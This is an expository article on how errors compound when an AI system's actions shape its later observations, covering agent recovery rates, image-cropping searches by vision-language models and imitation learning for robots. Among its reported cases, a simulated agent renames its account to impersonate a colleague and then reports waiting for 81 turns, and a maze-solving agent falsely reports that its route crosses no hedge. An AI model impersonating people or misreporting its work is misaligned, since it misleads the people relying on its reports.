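# Self-reinforcing errors when a model's actions determine its next observations

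## How errors behave when a model's actions choose its next observations

A self-reinforcing error is a mistake by an AI system that affects its later observations in a way that makes further mistakes more likely or larger. Such errors can arise wherever a system's actions affect what it observes next. Examples of such systems include a robot that moves its own camera, a recommender that learns from clicks on the items it selected, and a language model whose earlier output stays in its input during a long task.

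In everyday life, too, a mistake can determine what evidence a person sees next. A woman looking for a friend's house in a strange town turns left at a junction where she should have turned right. She now sees the houses and signs of the left-hand street and uses them to choose her next turn. If the street has a clear sign, she notices her mistake within a minute and walks back. If the two streets look alike, she may count to the third house, ring the bell, get no answer and sit down on the step to wait.

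If an image classifier sorting a folder of chest X-rays mislabels the fourth picture, the fifth picture doesn't change. Much of machine learning theory starts from this case and assumes that examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that this assumption fails when later observations depend on earlier actions, and that performance then often suffers in practice as well as in theory.

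An agent is a system that acts repeatedly in an environment and observes the results, such as a robot or a language model using tools. A policy is the rule, usually a trained model, that turns observations into actions. For a language-model agent, *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) defines the policy as a function of the user's goal and the agent's actions and observations so far. Agents operate in a closed loop, meaning each action affects the observations on which later actions depend. In an open loop, the system's actions do not affect the inputs it receives next. The X-ray classifier runs in an open loop, and so does a driving policy that engineers test on recorded video, because the recorded car stays in its lane whatever steering the policy outputs. A policy can therefore do very well on recordings and still leave the road when it controls a car.

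Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used. The cause can be external. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a crash predictor trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads. The system can also cause the shift itself, as when a recommender's choices drive some users away and leave an audience unlike the one it learned from. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) makes the same distinction in medicine, where a hospital model's data can change because the population ages or because decisions follow the model's predictions. Self-caused shift is not always a fault. A collision alert that works well changes its own data because drivers who heed it crash less, as intended. The shift becomes a problem when it results from an error and leads to further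 errors.

Some errors in a closed loop are accumulating errors, which add up over many steps without making one another more likely or larger. A clerk who mistypes one entry in a hundred leaves more wrong entries in a long ledger than in a short one, but none of them causes the next. Self-reinforcing errors do make later errors more likely or larger, by changing what the model observes. Lock-in, which the woman on the doorstep has nearly reached, is the state in which an error is almost never corrected because contrary evidence no longer arrives or is no longer used.

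### Errors that only add up

The usual baseline for long tasks assumes that errors accumulate and are never corrected. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets t steps right in a row with probability p^t. The 50% horizon, the task length at which the chance of success falls to one half, is then ln(0.5)/ln(p). This is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times longer, so small gains in accuracy per step can matter a lot over a long task.

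The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step and doesn't depend on what happened before. It also assumes that the model never corrects itself, so a single error makes the whole task fail. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states both assumptions and uses the formula only for intuition. The paper's experiments contradict the first assumption, because many models made more mistakes when their context already contained some, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning.

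Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a model close to the baseline, with a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need for the task, explained agents' success on a suite of research-engineering tasks. In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate after a reanalysis of the data (*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*). The better model has an extra parameter, k, which equals 1 when the failure rate is constant and is below 1 when the rate falls as the task goes on. Estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6. With that value, an agent succeeds on about 20% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, where a constant rate would give 6%. On tasks a tenth as long as the horizon, it succeeds 84% of the time, compared with 93% under a constant rate.

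A falling failure rate is at most weak evidence against self-reinforcement. The rate is an average over runs that have not failed yet. When some tasks are harder than others, this average falls even if the rate within each run is constant, because runs on hard tasks tend to fail early and leave a larger share of easy ones. Self-reinforcement concerns the failure rate along a single run, given everything that has happened in it, which Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) separate from the average in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

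### Going off course and coming back

A model in which the system can recover from errors needs at least two states, on course and off course. Let a be the chance per step that a system on course goes off course, and let b, the recovery rate, be the chance per step that a system off course returns. If x is the probability of being off course now, the probability one step later is x(1 − b) + (1 − x)a. This probability stops changing when departures balance returns, that is, when (1 − x)a = xb, so the long-run share of time off course is a/(a + b).

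With a = 0.01 and b = 0.2, the share is just under 5%, and an average excursion lasts five steps. With the same error rate but b = 0, the model reduces to the p^t baseline, so 63% of runs have gone off course by step 100 and none of them returns.

An error can reinforce itself by lowering b, raising a, or both. It lowers b when the woman sits down and stops reading street signs. It raises a if the system gets back on course but something left over from the first mistake, such as a half-finished edit, later causes another error. Lowering b from 0.2 to 0.02 increases the off-course share from 5% to 33%. Raising a from 0.01 to 0.05 instead increases it to 20%, and the two changes together increase it to 71%.

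Lock-in is the extreme case, where b is near zero, and a system can reach it gradually. Suppose the chance of recovery is 20% on the first step after an error and halves with each further step off course. About 65% of excursions would then never end. If the chance stayed at 20%, about 99% would end within 20 steps.

Measured recovery rates give an idea of how large b is in practice. Duan and colleagues marked 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of language-model agents and checked which ones the agents resolved without outside help. Agents recovered from 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. Recovery typically took two or three steps, but the slowest took 78. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 65.9%. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small model, later fixed only 18.74% of its erroneous steps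 in tool-use tasks.

These figures are shares of errors rather than rates per step, but they still constrain b. If every desktop error had the same constant recovery rate, a typical recovery time of two steps would put that rate near 30% per step, and only about 3% of errors would remain after ten more steps. The actual share was 45%. Part of the gap exists because some runs ended too soon after the error for the agent to have a fair chance to recover. For the rest, either some errors are hard to recover from at the start, or recovery gets less likely the longer an agent stays off course. Only the second would be self-reinforcement, but the published figures aren't enough to distinguish the two.

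The same difficulty affects most evidence that errors cause more errors. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent built on GPT-4 whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The failed edit may have made later success less likely, or the file may have been hard to edit from the start. Experimenters can distinguish these explanations by planting errors in some runs and not in others, as some studies in later sections do.

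Recovery might also be self-reinforcing. In the runs that Duan and colleagues studied, agents that had recovered from one error went on to recover from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, against 47.5% of later errors of a different type. They suggest that the first recovery gives the agent a fix it can reuse. Selection could produce the same pattern, since an agent that fixed one error of a given type has shown that it can fix that type. Partial recovery did little to help agents finish tasks. They finished 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none.

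An uncorrected error may also become irreversible, as when an agent sends a payment based on it. Wang and colleagues model this by adding a third state, irreversible failure. In their example, which uses made-up rates, each step has a 3% chance of error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming irreversible. Without recovery, about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure through step 100. With a recovery rate of 25%, about 60% do.

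Their example of lock-in is a run from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The agent didn't use the evidence available to it, which seems to be common. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the run contradicted the error before the end, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Since the sample contains only failures, it doesn't show how often agents act on such evidence and go on to succeed.

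### Errors that have a size

Being on or off course is too coarse a description for a robot whose gripper is a few millimetres out. For errors that have a size, the simplest model is

e(t+1) = g · e(t) + new error.

Here e(t) is the size of the error at step t, and the growth factor g is the ratio of e(t+1) to e(t), including the effect of the system's response to the error.

If each step adds a new error of 1 cm, the total with g = 0.8 levels off at 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 cm, however long the run. With g = 1, old errors neither shrink nor grow, so the total reaches 1 m after 100 steps. With g = 1.1, it passes 11 m after 50 steps and 1.3 km after 100. A real gripper would hit something before getting that far, and a constant g describes only the early part of the growth. The new error per step is the same in all three cases, so the large differences in the total come from modest changes in how the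 system responds to its own error.

The factor can also be negative. Someone who finds the shower too cold and turns the tap too far makes the water too hot, then too cold again. If g = −0.5, each swing is half as large as the one before and the temperature settles, but if g = −1.2, each swing is 20% larger.

The equation appears in different fields. *Learning Collective Dynamics with Differentiable Gaussian Representations* (2026) derives it, as an upper bound, for an approximate model that runs on its own earlier states. The derivation splits the gap between the approximate and exact states after one step into two parts. The first is the new error the approximation makes from its current state. The second is the distance between the states the exact rule would produce from the wrong state and from the right one, which g limits to a multiple of the existing error. *Tools as Continuous Flow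 for Evolving Agentic Reasoning* (2026) applies the same inequality to a language-model agent that calls tools, and proves that feedback with a factor below 1 keeps the summed error at or below what uncorrected accumulation would give. With a factor of one half, for instance, a mistake adds at most twice its own size to that sum, however long the run. The proof assumes that the factor is below 1 and doesn't establish whether this is true of any given agent.

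Feedback can correct errors as well as enlarge them, as control engineers have long known. According to Åström's lecture notes *Feedback Fundamentals* (2019), feedback can damp disturbances and make good systems from bad components, but it may also cause instability, and it feeds measurement noise into the system. An open-loop system can't correct its errors at all, because it doesn't measure the results of its actions.

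*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) simulates a small neural network that helps a conventional controller move a joint. The joint gets disproportionately harder to control as it swings further out. The network learned from 150 samples of small movements, in which this effect hardly appears, and then had to help with large ones. With its weights frozen, 64 of 100 runs diverged. In the other 36, the mean squared tracking error was 0.12, compared with 0.0044 for a network that kept learning during use with a cap on the size of each update. Faster learning without the cap was far worse than no learning, with an error of 19.3. Lippi attributes the divergence to the network's effect on its own inputs. That is probably only part of the cause, since the experimenter imposed the switch from small to large movements.

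An error can influence later steps only if something carries it forward. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *AgentRewind* that an agent's early errors can spread through both its context, the text it works from, and the state of its environment. In the cases that follow, the error persists in the physical scene, the training data, the transcript of the agent's steps, or the notes the agent keeps for later.

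## An image-reading model that zooms in on the wrong place

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Most of these models turn an image, whatever its size, into a fixed number of visual tokens, the units the network computes with. A snapshot of a cat and a satellite photograph of a harbour may get the same number. Each token then stands for a large patch of the harbour, and a lorry on the quay is lost before the model begins to reason about it. *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) is named after this problem.

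Processing every pixel at full detail would avoid the blur, but the computation required grows with the number of pixels. *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model needs more than 1,800 times as much computation for a 900×1600 street scene as for a 28×28 handwritten digit. Cropping requires less computation. The model calls a tool that cuts out a rectangle and enlarges it, and the whole token allowance goes to that rectangle. A crop with a ninth of the image's area gets nine times as many tokens per unit of area.

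The model chooses its first rectangle from the blurred view alone. If it picks the wrong one, it gets a sharp picture of the wrong part of the photograph, and it chooses the next crop with that picture in its context. The photograph hasn't changed, so the model could go back to the overview and start again. Whether it does depends on what the wrong crop shows and how many zooms remain.

In 1988 Ruzena Bajcsy described active perception as purposefully controlling how a system gathers data. The same year, John Aloimonos and colleagues argued that a system perceives better if it controls its sensors and the geometry of its view. *Active Visual Perception* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as active perception only if the system chooses it partly for the visual evidence it expects to gain, so a robot on a fixed route doesn't qualify, even though its pictures keep changing.

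### Choosing a crop as one chooses an experiment

Liu and colleagues treat each crop as an experiment. A scientist with money for ten experiments picks those most likely to settle the question, and a model with ten turns should pick its crops in the same way. An exact calculation would have to average over everything each crop might show and over every later choice, which isn't feasible for a huge image. They replace it with a score for a crop d:

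J(d) = coverage(d) × resolution(d).

Coverage is the model's current estimate of the probability that the target lies inside the crop. Resolution is the probability that the model can make out the target at that magnification, and it rises with the number of tokens per unit of area. Suppose the model has a 2% chance of making out a small boat in the overview. The overview shows the whole image, so its coverage is 1 and it scores 0.02. A crop of the most likely ninth of the image, with a 60% chance of containing the boat and a 90% chance of showing it clearly, scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. An equally sharp crop of a ninth with an estimated 1% chance of containing the boat scores 0.009.

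Deriving this score from expected information gain requires three assumptions. The first is that the model's beliefs about the target's location and about the answer are independent during planning. The second is that the model can distinguish a view that resolves the target from one that is blurred or empty. The third is that it never misreads a target it has resolved.

The same framework shows how to update after a miss. If the sharp crop of the most likely ninth shows no boat, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the boat is there from 60% to 13% and raises the probability that it is elsewhere from 40% to 87%. If the view is blurred, failing to see a boat should barely change the original probabilities, because the boat would be invisible even if it were there.

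FOVEA, the search procedure in the study, relies on the model to infer from the earlier crops in its context where the target might still be, rather than computing such a map of beliefs. When the model requests a crop, FOVEA intercepts the request and makes a smaller and a larger variant. It then asks the same model three times per candidate whether the crop contains enough information to answer the question. The greedy version executes the candidate with the most yeses. The look-ahead version simulates each candidate, asks the model where it would crop next, and scores the crops around that next choice.

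Looking ahead matters because a useful first step can seem worthless on its own. A wide view may locate a line of small print without making it legible. A close-up would be sharp enough to read, but one taken at random would probably miss the print. Nothing in a greedy search favors the wide view. In one of the study's examples, a greedy agent looking for a clock tower picked out a tall shape on a pier and kept zooming in on it. The shape turned out to be part of a crane or a lamp post, and the agent could not go back to the other buildings.

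Liu and colleagues compared the versions on 150 questions about remote-sensing images, using the open model Qwen3-VL-30B. A standard tool-using loop, which executes the model's crop requests unchanged, answered 45.1% correctly. Greedy FOVEA reached 47.6% and look-ahead 54.7%. With crops chosen by people, the model reached 68.0%, so look-ahead closed about two fifths of the gap. Look-ahead used 9.5 times as many input tokens and 55 times as many output tokens as the standard loop. The model still answered 32% of the questions incorrectly with human-chosen crops, and these errors violate the third assumption. In one of them, the crop clearly showed four orange structures, but the model counted three.

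### Two searches that went wrong

In one failed look-ahead search, the target was a rectangular patch of grass with a white circular pattern. The pattern was invisible in the overview, so the model gave the patch almost no probability. Because the search favours places the model is uncertain about, it treated the patch as resolved background, an area already seen and found empty, and cropped more ambiguous-looking places instead. Those crops didn't contain the patch, so they gave the model no evidence against its first judgement.

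This is a mistake under the study's own update rule, because failing to see the pattern in a view too coarse to show it is no evidence that the pattern is absent. Correct updating afterwards is slow to repair the mistake. If the true location starts with a probability of 0.5%, ruling out the most likely ninth in the boat example raises that probability only to 1.1%. An agent with ten turns will probably run out of turns before it reaches the true location.

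In the other search, the question was about the largest of several football fields in an image. A smaller field stood out in the overview and seemed likely to be very informative, so the agent zoomed in on fields like it. By the time it had established that they were too small, it had used all its turns without looking at the largest field.

The recovery rate was close to zero in the search for the grass. In the football search, the agent rejected its wrong guesses, but too slowly for its budget. The lookalike slowed it down because a close-up of a football field is what a correct crop would show, apart from the size, whereas the agent could have rejected a car park at a glance. The agent's prompt may also have made misses harder to correct, because it included advice to get more detail by cropping images the agent had already zoomed in on. This is sensible after a hit, but after a miss the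 new crop can't show anything outside the wrong one.

*PixelEyes* (2026) reports that agents of this kind often crop in loops until they exceed their turn limit. To get out, a model has to notice the loop and pick an earlier view to return to. The paper argues that a model that could perceive well enough to do this wouldn't have missed the target in the first place. That claim is too strong, because a model can miss a target in a blurred overview and still easily see that a sharp crop shows the wrong thing.

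Liu and colleagues have evidence that models can recognise a miss. They divided each of the 150 images into a 3×3 grid and asked the model which cells contained the target. They then showed it a sharp crop of an irrelevant area and asked again. The probability it gave that area fell to nearly zero, and the probability it gave the true location rose. The test is easier than a real search, since the experimenters picked a clearly irrelevant area and asked directly for a revised location. Still, it suggests that the loops occur more because models don't act on a miss unless asked than because they can't recognise one.

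### How much depends on the first guess

Liu and colleagues sorted the failures on 50 remote-sensing questions into three groups by where the error arose. In the first group, the correct region never entered the set of candidate crops. In the second, it entered the set but the search picked another crop. In the third, the search picked the correct region but the model still answered wrongly.

| Outcome | One starting guess | Nine starting guesses |
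|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25 | 27 |
| Correct region never proposed | 25 | 7 |
| Proposed but not selected | 0 | 3 |
| Selected but misread | 0 | 13 |

With one starting guess, the model had three candidate crops. In all 25 failures, none of the three was the correct region, so better selection among them could not have helped. Nine guesses gave 27 candidates and cut such failures to 7. But accuracy rose only from 50% to 54%, because in most of the questions where the extra guesses added the correct region, the model then misread it. These misreadings accounted for 13 of the 23 remaining failures.

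A better first guess therefore helps less than the first column suggests. That column contains no misreadings, which is odd because the model misread a third of the human-chosen crops in the main test. One explanation is that targets visible in the overview are also easier to read close up, in which case the extra guesses would have brought in the hard cases. In a separate check on 50 questions of the same type, the model's accuracy with human-chosen crops was 52%.

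Looking at the wrong region is a common cause of failure on easier images too. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) examined the errors of Qwen3-VL-8B on V*, a test of finding small objects, where the model answered 88% of questions correctly. About 74% of its errors came mainly from looking at an irrelevant region. A version trained with rewards for correct final answers got 90% of questions right, and 79% of its errors had this cause. Per hundred questions, wrong regions caused about nine errors before the training and eight after it. The study also measured the model's uncertainty as it wrote each token. Uncertainty was more than twice as high for the coordinates of a crop as for ordinary reasoning, and almost zero for the final answer. A model can therefore be confident in its answer even when it was unsure where to look.

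These counts don't show that a wrong crop led to further wrong crops, since a model may look in one wrong place and then answer. Tasks in which later steps build on the first region provide stronger evidence. In *VistaHop* (2026), agents start from something in an image and search for further evidence about it. Of 320 failed runs, 27.5% involved a wrong or missing starting point, such as the wrong logo or person. The error spread through the rest of the run because retrieval depended on that choice, and search results about the wrong company, for example, may still agree with one another.

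Giving one agent the views that another chose tests more directly whether its own choices are at fault. *3DHarnessBench* (2026) has agents write code that reproduces a three-dimensional object. Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M3 did worse when they had to choose their own viewpoints. Gemini's reconstructions improved substantially when it received the views that Claude Fable 5 had chosen, so its own choice of views had limited its performance. MiniMax M3 had trouble both choosing views and using good ones. The comparison covered only ten objects.

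Stronger models seem to do better when they can choose what to look at. In *NexSight* (2026), a set of questions about long videos, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 54.5% correctly when it could choose what to watch, compared with 43.6% when it was given 128 evenly spaced frames.

### Reasoning that corrects an early guess

An agent that searches an image writes down its conclusions, and these stay in its context. If it writes after the first crop that the target must be in the north-east, it could keep searching there because of that note. This would be a visual counterpart of self-conditioning.

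Liu and colleagues tested this on 50 remote-sensing questions by deleting the model's intermediate reasoning while keeping the same sequence of crops. Accuracy fell from 66% to 48%. If the reasoning had mostly made the model stick to its early guesses, deleting it should have raised accuracy. In one example, the model revised its early guess and answered correctly when it had its reasoning, but chose the wrong quadrant of the image without it.

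On these questions, reasoning corrected more early guesses than it entrenched. The figure is a net effect of nine questions, so the notes may still have done harm in some cases. A more serious limitation is that both versions received the same crops. The experiment shows that reasoning helps a model combine what it has seen, but it doesn't test whether reasoning leads the model to look in better places. Testing that would require letting each version choose its own crops.

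*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) found that models often request a crop and then answer without relying on it. The paper traces this to training questions that a model can answer from the overview alone, since a correct answer then earns the reward even if the crop was useless. Ignoring the crop makes a wrong one less harmful, but it also prevents a good one from correcting a wrong first impression.

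### A test of looking repeatedly

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) introduced ActiveVision, a benchmark that tests whether models return to an image as they reason. It has 17 tasks with five images each. In some, the model counts scattered items, such as closed loops in a tangle of rope. In others, it follows a path or curve step by step, or compares shapes that are far apart in the picture. A program places the items at random and draws new shapes for every image, so that no short description contains the answer. An image generator then turns the drawing into something like a photograph.

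The models received each image once and had no tools, so they could only re-examine it inside the network. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 9 of the 85 items (10.6%), while Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per item. More reasoning helped little. Going from no reasoning to the maximum raised GPT-5.5's score from 2.4% to 10.6% and its cost per item nearly a hundredfold. GPT-5.5 also scored 2.4% without the image.

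On three path-following tasks, most attempts went wrong within the first two steps, and no model completed any path correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models lose their place at the start instead of drifting gradually. But their measure counts a path as lost at the first wrong step, so it can't show whether a model later returned to the correct path.

Zhang and colleagues got different results with coding agents that could write image-processing programs and inspect the output. The agent built on Fable 5 solved 50.6% of the items, the one on GPT-5.5 solved 37.6%, and the one on Claude Opus 4.8 solved 24.7%. Some of their failures resembled those caused by a badly chosen crop. In one maze, an agent's program converted the photograph to black and white and turned a shadowed hedge into a corridor. A second program then found a route through the gap. The agent drew the route on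 the picture and reported that it never crossed a hedge, though a person glancing at that picture would have noticed the mistake. The agent had relied on the clean, plausible maze produced by its first action instead of the original photograph.

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests more recent models on reading scientific images with code and inspection tools. In early November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%. Models often answered wrongly even after inspecting an image at length. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored about the same, at 60% and 59%, although Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. The test differs enough from ActiveVision that these scores are weak evidence of how the same models would do there, but they make it doubtful that more looks alone would solve the problem.

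### Making a model look somewhere else

Several methods broaden the search so that less depends on the first guess. In *Four Tokens to Find Waldo* (2026), the model proposes several regions at once and inspects them in parallel. On all five benchmarks, it needed only three turns to beat systems trained to crop over many turns. PixelEyes keeps a list of the regions already searched and the coordinates that failed, and directs the next crop to a new area unless a strong clue justifies zooming in further. Neither method removes the difficulty of the white pattern on the grass. *Four Tokens to Find Waldo* acknowledges that a search starting from the overview can't find a target that leaves no trace there, unless the model scans the whole image. Inspecting some regions that look empty, in case they reveal something, would be a form of exploration.

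Training can also target the choice of crop. A reward for the final answer penalises a good crop if the model misreads it, and rewards a useless one if the model guesses right. *Learning Where to Look* avoids this by rewinding to just before an uncertain crop and having the model try several alternatives. A second model judges whether each crop contains enough evidence, and the reward applies only to the tokens that specified the crop. Accuracy rose by 4.1 to 4.7 percentage points on three benchmarks for an 8-billion-parameter model and by 10.0 to 15.8 points for a 2-billion-parameter one.

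In *ZoomLynx*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) train a model to recover from its own misses. When the model's first crop misses the target, they keep both the request and the resulting image. A larger, stronger model continues the search from there, and the original model learns from the corrected continuation. The training examples therefore include situations caused by the model's own mistakes, which a collection of perfect searches would not contain.

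To test recovery, Wei and colleagues force the same bad first crop on the model before and after training and let each version continue from there. In one example, the question is how many arches a bridge has, and the forced crop shows only water. The trained model finds the bridge with a later crop and counts six arches. Because both versions start from the same error, differences in difficulty between images don't distort the comparison. After training, the model was better at recovering the evidence and at answering correctly. Accuracy on V* rose by 13.6 points, but that gain comes from the whole training mixture, which also taught the model when to zoom and when to give up. A further round of training that penalized each zoom reduced some calls, but it also made the model skip more of the zooms it needed and answer more of the questions that had no answer.

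Another safeguard is to keep the original pictures available, which gives the model at least a way out of the trap in the maze example. *VISTA* (He, 2026) describes a system that stores every past observation unaltered and lets the model call it up again. With this system, Claude Opus 5.0's score rose from 40.68 to a perfect 100 on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles scored on how efficiently the player acts. The system also changes how the model sees the game, so the stored pictures may account for only part of the gain.

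A robot has to move physically to take a second look. *I-Perceive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that takes an instruction and a few pictures of a room and predicts where the camera should go. After each move, the new picture is added to the input for the next prediction, so the view can keep improving. *ActiveScale* (Li, 2026) trains a robot on 1,000 hours of first-person recordings from people and robots, in which the camera moves as part of the task. The policy in *ActiveWAM* (2026) controls the robot's gaze as well as its arms. When test conditions differed from training in several ways at once, it succeeded in 53.3% of attempts, compared with 41.7% for a baseline that used the raw history of observations. In its successful runs on one set of tasks, the gaze moved about three quarters of a second before the action.

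A searching robot must also determine when to stop looking. In *Act, Sense, Act*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to lift bowls to find a hidden cylinder and to open a cabinet to find a bottle. One part of its network predicts at each moment whether the robot has found what it needs. When the prediction turns positive, the instruction changes from searching to grasping. A false positive would end the search and make the arm reach for the wrong thing. The robot's visual memory holds the current frame and five frames from the previous five seconds. During a longer search, a shelf it has already checked drops out of that memory, and the robot may search it again.

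## Robots that drift away from the demonstrations they learned from

Engineers often teach a robot arm a task by steering it through the task many times. Each recorded demonstration pairs the robot's observations, such as camera images and joint positions, with the actions the person chose. Behaviour cloning uses ordinary supervised learning to train a policy that predicts the person's action from the observation. In 1988, Dean Pomerleau described a neural network that learned to steer a vehicle this way.

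Suppose a person shows a robot fifty times how to put a peg into a hole. She is skilled, so the peg always comes down within a millimetre or two of the right line, and the robot's policy learns what to do there. When the robot later does the task itself, a slightly wrong action leaves the peg 4 mm to the left. The next image shows the peg where no demonstration had it, so the policy has to extrapolate. If its next action is worse, the image after that will be even less like the demonstrations. The demonstrator's skill is part of the problem, because she never had to correct a stray peg and so never showed the robot how.

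A low prediction error on new demonstrations is weak evidence that a policy will stay close to the demonstrated behavior. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) gave policies the same information on simulated tasks and changed only the scale of the inputs, for instance by multiplying the position coordinates by 10. The policies had almost identical prediction errors on demonstrations, but their success rates differed substantially. Success depended more closely on the error in situations that the policies themselves reached. They could measure that error because their demonstrator was a program that could produce a new plan for any situation.

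### A quadratic bound and a linear one

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how badly such a policy can do, and the limit grows with the square of the task's length. In outline, let T be the number of steps and ε the average chance per step that the policy departs from the demonstrator's action in situations the demonstrator reached. Until its first mistake, the policy is in such situations, so the probability of a first mistake somewhere in the run is at most Tε. After that mistake, its training puts no limit on its errors, and it may get every remaining step wrong. That costs at most T mistakes, so the expected number is at most

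Tε × T = T²ε.

With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, linear growth would give Tε = 0.1 expected mistakes per run, while the quadratic bound is 10. A policy reaches that bound if it makes all its errors on the first step, so that one run in ten starts wrong and stays wrong for all 100 steps. If the errors are spread evenly across the steps, the worst case is about 4.9. Both figures assume the policy never recovers from an error. If it has a 20% chance of recovering at each step, the expected number of mistakes drops to about 0.5.

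Ross and colleagues removed one factor of T by changing where the training data come from. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what she would have done in each of them.
4. Add her answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

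Steps 2 and 3 produce on-policy data, meaning data from situations that the model's own actions lead to. In the peg example, the demonstrator would now have to say what to do when the peg is 4 mm to the left.

The proof uses a result from online learning, where a learner chooses a policy in each round and then finds out its loss. A learner has no regret if its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. In DAgger, each policy's loss is measured in the situations that policy reached. A low average loss therefore means that at least one policy does well in the situations it creates, which ordinary behaviour cloning can't guarantee.

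The resulting bound is roughly uTε, where ε is the error rate of the best available policy on the combined data and u is the most mistakes that one wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over right after it. Both must be small for the bound to be useful. If the demonstrator can recover from any mistake within five steps, u is about 5 and the bound for the 100-step example is 0.5 mistakes. If a mistake makes the robot drop a glass, u is close to 100 and the bound is back at 10. The error rate may also be well above 0.001, since the policy now has to match the demonstrator in awkward situations as well as tidy ones.

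DAgger also needs a demonstrator who can specify the right action for situations the robot reached, which is hard to do from recordings of a moving arm. In human-gated DAgger, the demonstrator instead watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong, and her corrections become the new training data.

### How errors can grow in a stable system

Both bounds treat an action as either right or wrong, which suits a choice among a few options. A robot arm's commands are continuous, so the policy makes a small error at every step, such as predicting a movement of 10.3 mm where the demonstrator moved 10.4 mm. The outcome depends on whether those errors shrink or grow.

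*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, deterministic policy trained only on demonstrations can have an error in use that is larger than its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the demonstrator is also smooth and deterministic and the system is exponentially stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast. The result holds whatever algorithm trains the policy, including offline reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards in recorded data.

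A learned policy can destabilize a robot arm that is stable both under fixed commands and under the demonstrator's control. Suppose the arm is 1 mm to the left of where it should be. Under fixed commands, its mechanics halve the deviation at each step, so the deviation's growth factor per step, g, is 0.5. The demonstrator also steers back a little, which lowers g to 0.2. But deviations hardly occur in her demonstrations, so a policy can fit the demonstrations almost perfectly and still react wrongly to a deviation. If its reaction adds 0.7 to the 0.5 from the mechanics, g becomes 1.2. The deviation then grows from 1 mm to 38 mm in 20 steps, and would reach 1.5 m in 40.

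The theorem concerns the worst case. Every algorithm of this kind fails in this way on some system, but a given robot may tolerate errors much better. A policy may also avoid this failure if it isn't smooth, if it uses more than the current state, if its randomness depends strongly on the state, or if the demonstrations are spread out widely enough. Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that the first three exceptions help explain why some popular robot learning methods work, including action chunking, in which a policy predicts several actions from one observation and the robot carries them out before observing again.

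The result is worse for a system that is unstable without control, such as a broom balanced on a palm. No algorithm that learns only from the demonstrator's own runs can rule out exponential growth in error. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) restate both results in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. They note that with discrete actions, a different training loss may be enough to remove the harmful dependence on task length. For continuous actions, they looked for remedies in how the policy acts and how people collect the data.

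### Two remedies with proofs

The first remedy is action chunking, and it requires a system that is stable by itself. To make this precise, compare two runs that start from different states and receive different commands. The system is stable if the gap between them obeys

gap(t) ≤ C · ρ^(t−1) · gap(1) + C · Σ ρ^(t−1−k) · d(k),

where d(k) is the difference between the two commands at step k, the sum runs over all earlier steps, C is at least 1 and ρ lies between 0 and 1. The effect of the initial gap fades by a factor of ρ per step, and so does the effect of every difference in commands. Since C can be larger than 1, a gap may grow for a while before it shrinks.

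The policy reacts to the robot's deviation only at the start of each chunk of actions. While the robot carries out the chunk, the system's own stability shrinks the deviation. Suppose that a bad reaction multiplies the deviation by 5 and that each step halves it. If the policy reacts at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of 2.5 per step. With three-step chunks, it is multiplied by 5/8 per chunk, so it shrinks toward zero. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the overreaction, so a reaction ten times as bad would need chunks of six steps. Zhang and colleagues proved that with long enough chunks, the total error when the policy runs is at most a constant multiple of its error on the demonstrations, however long the task.

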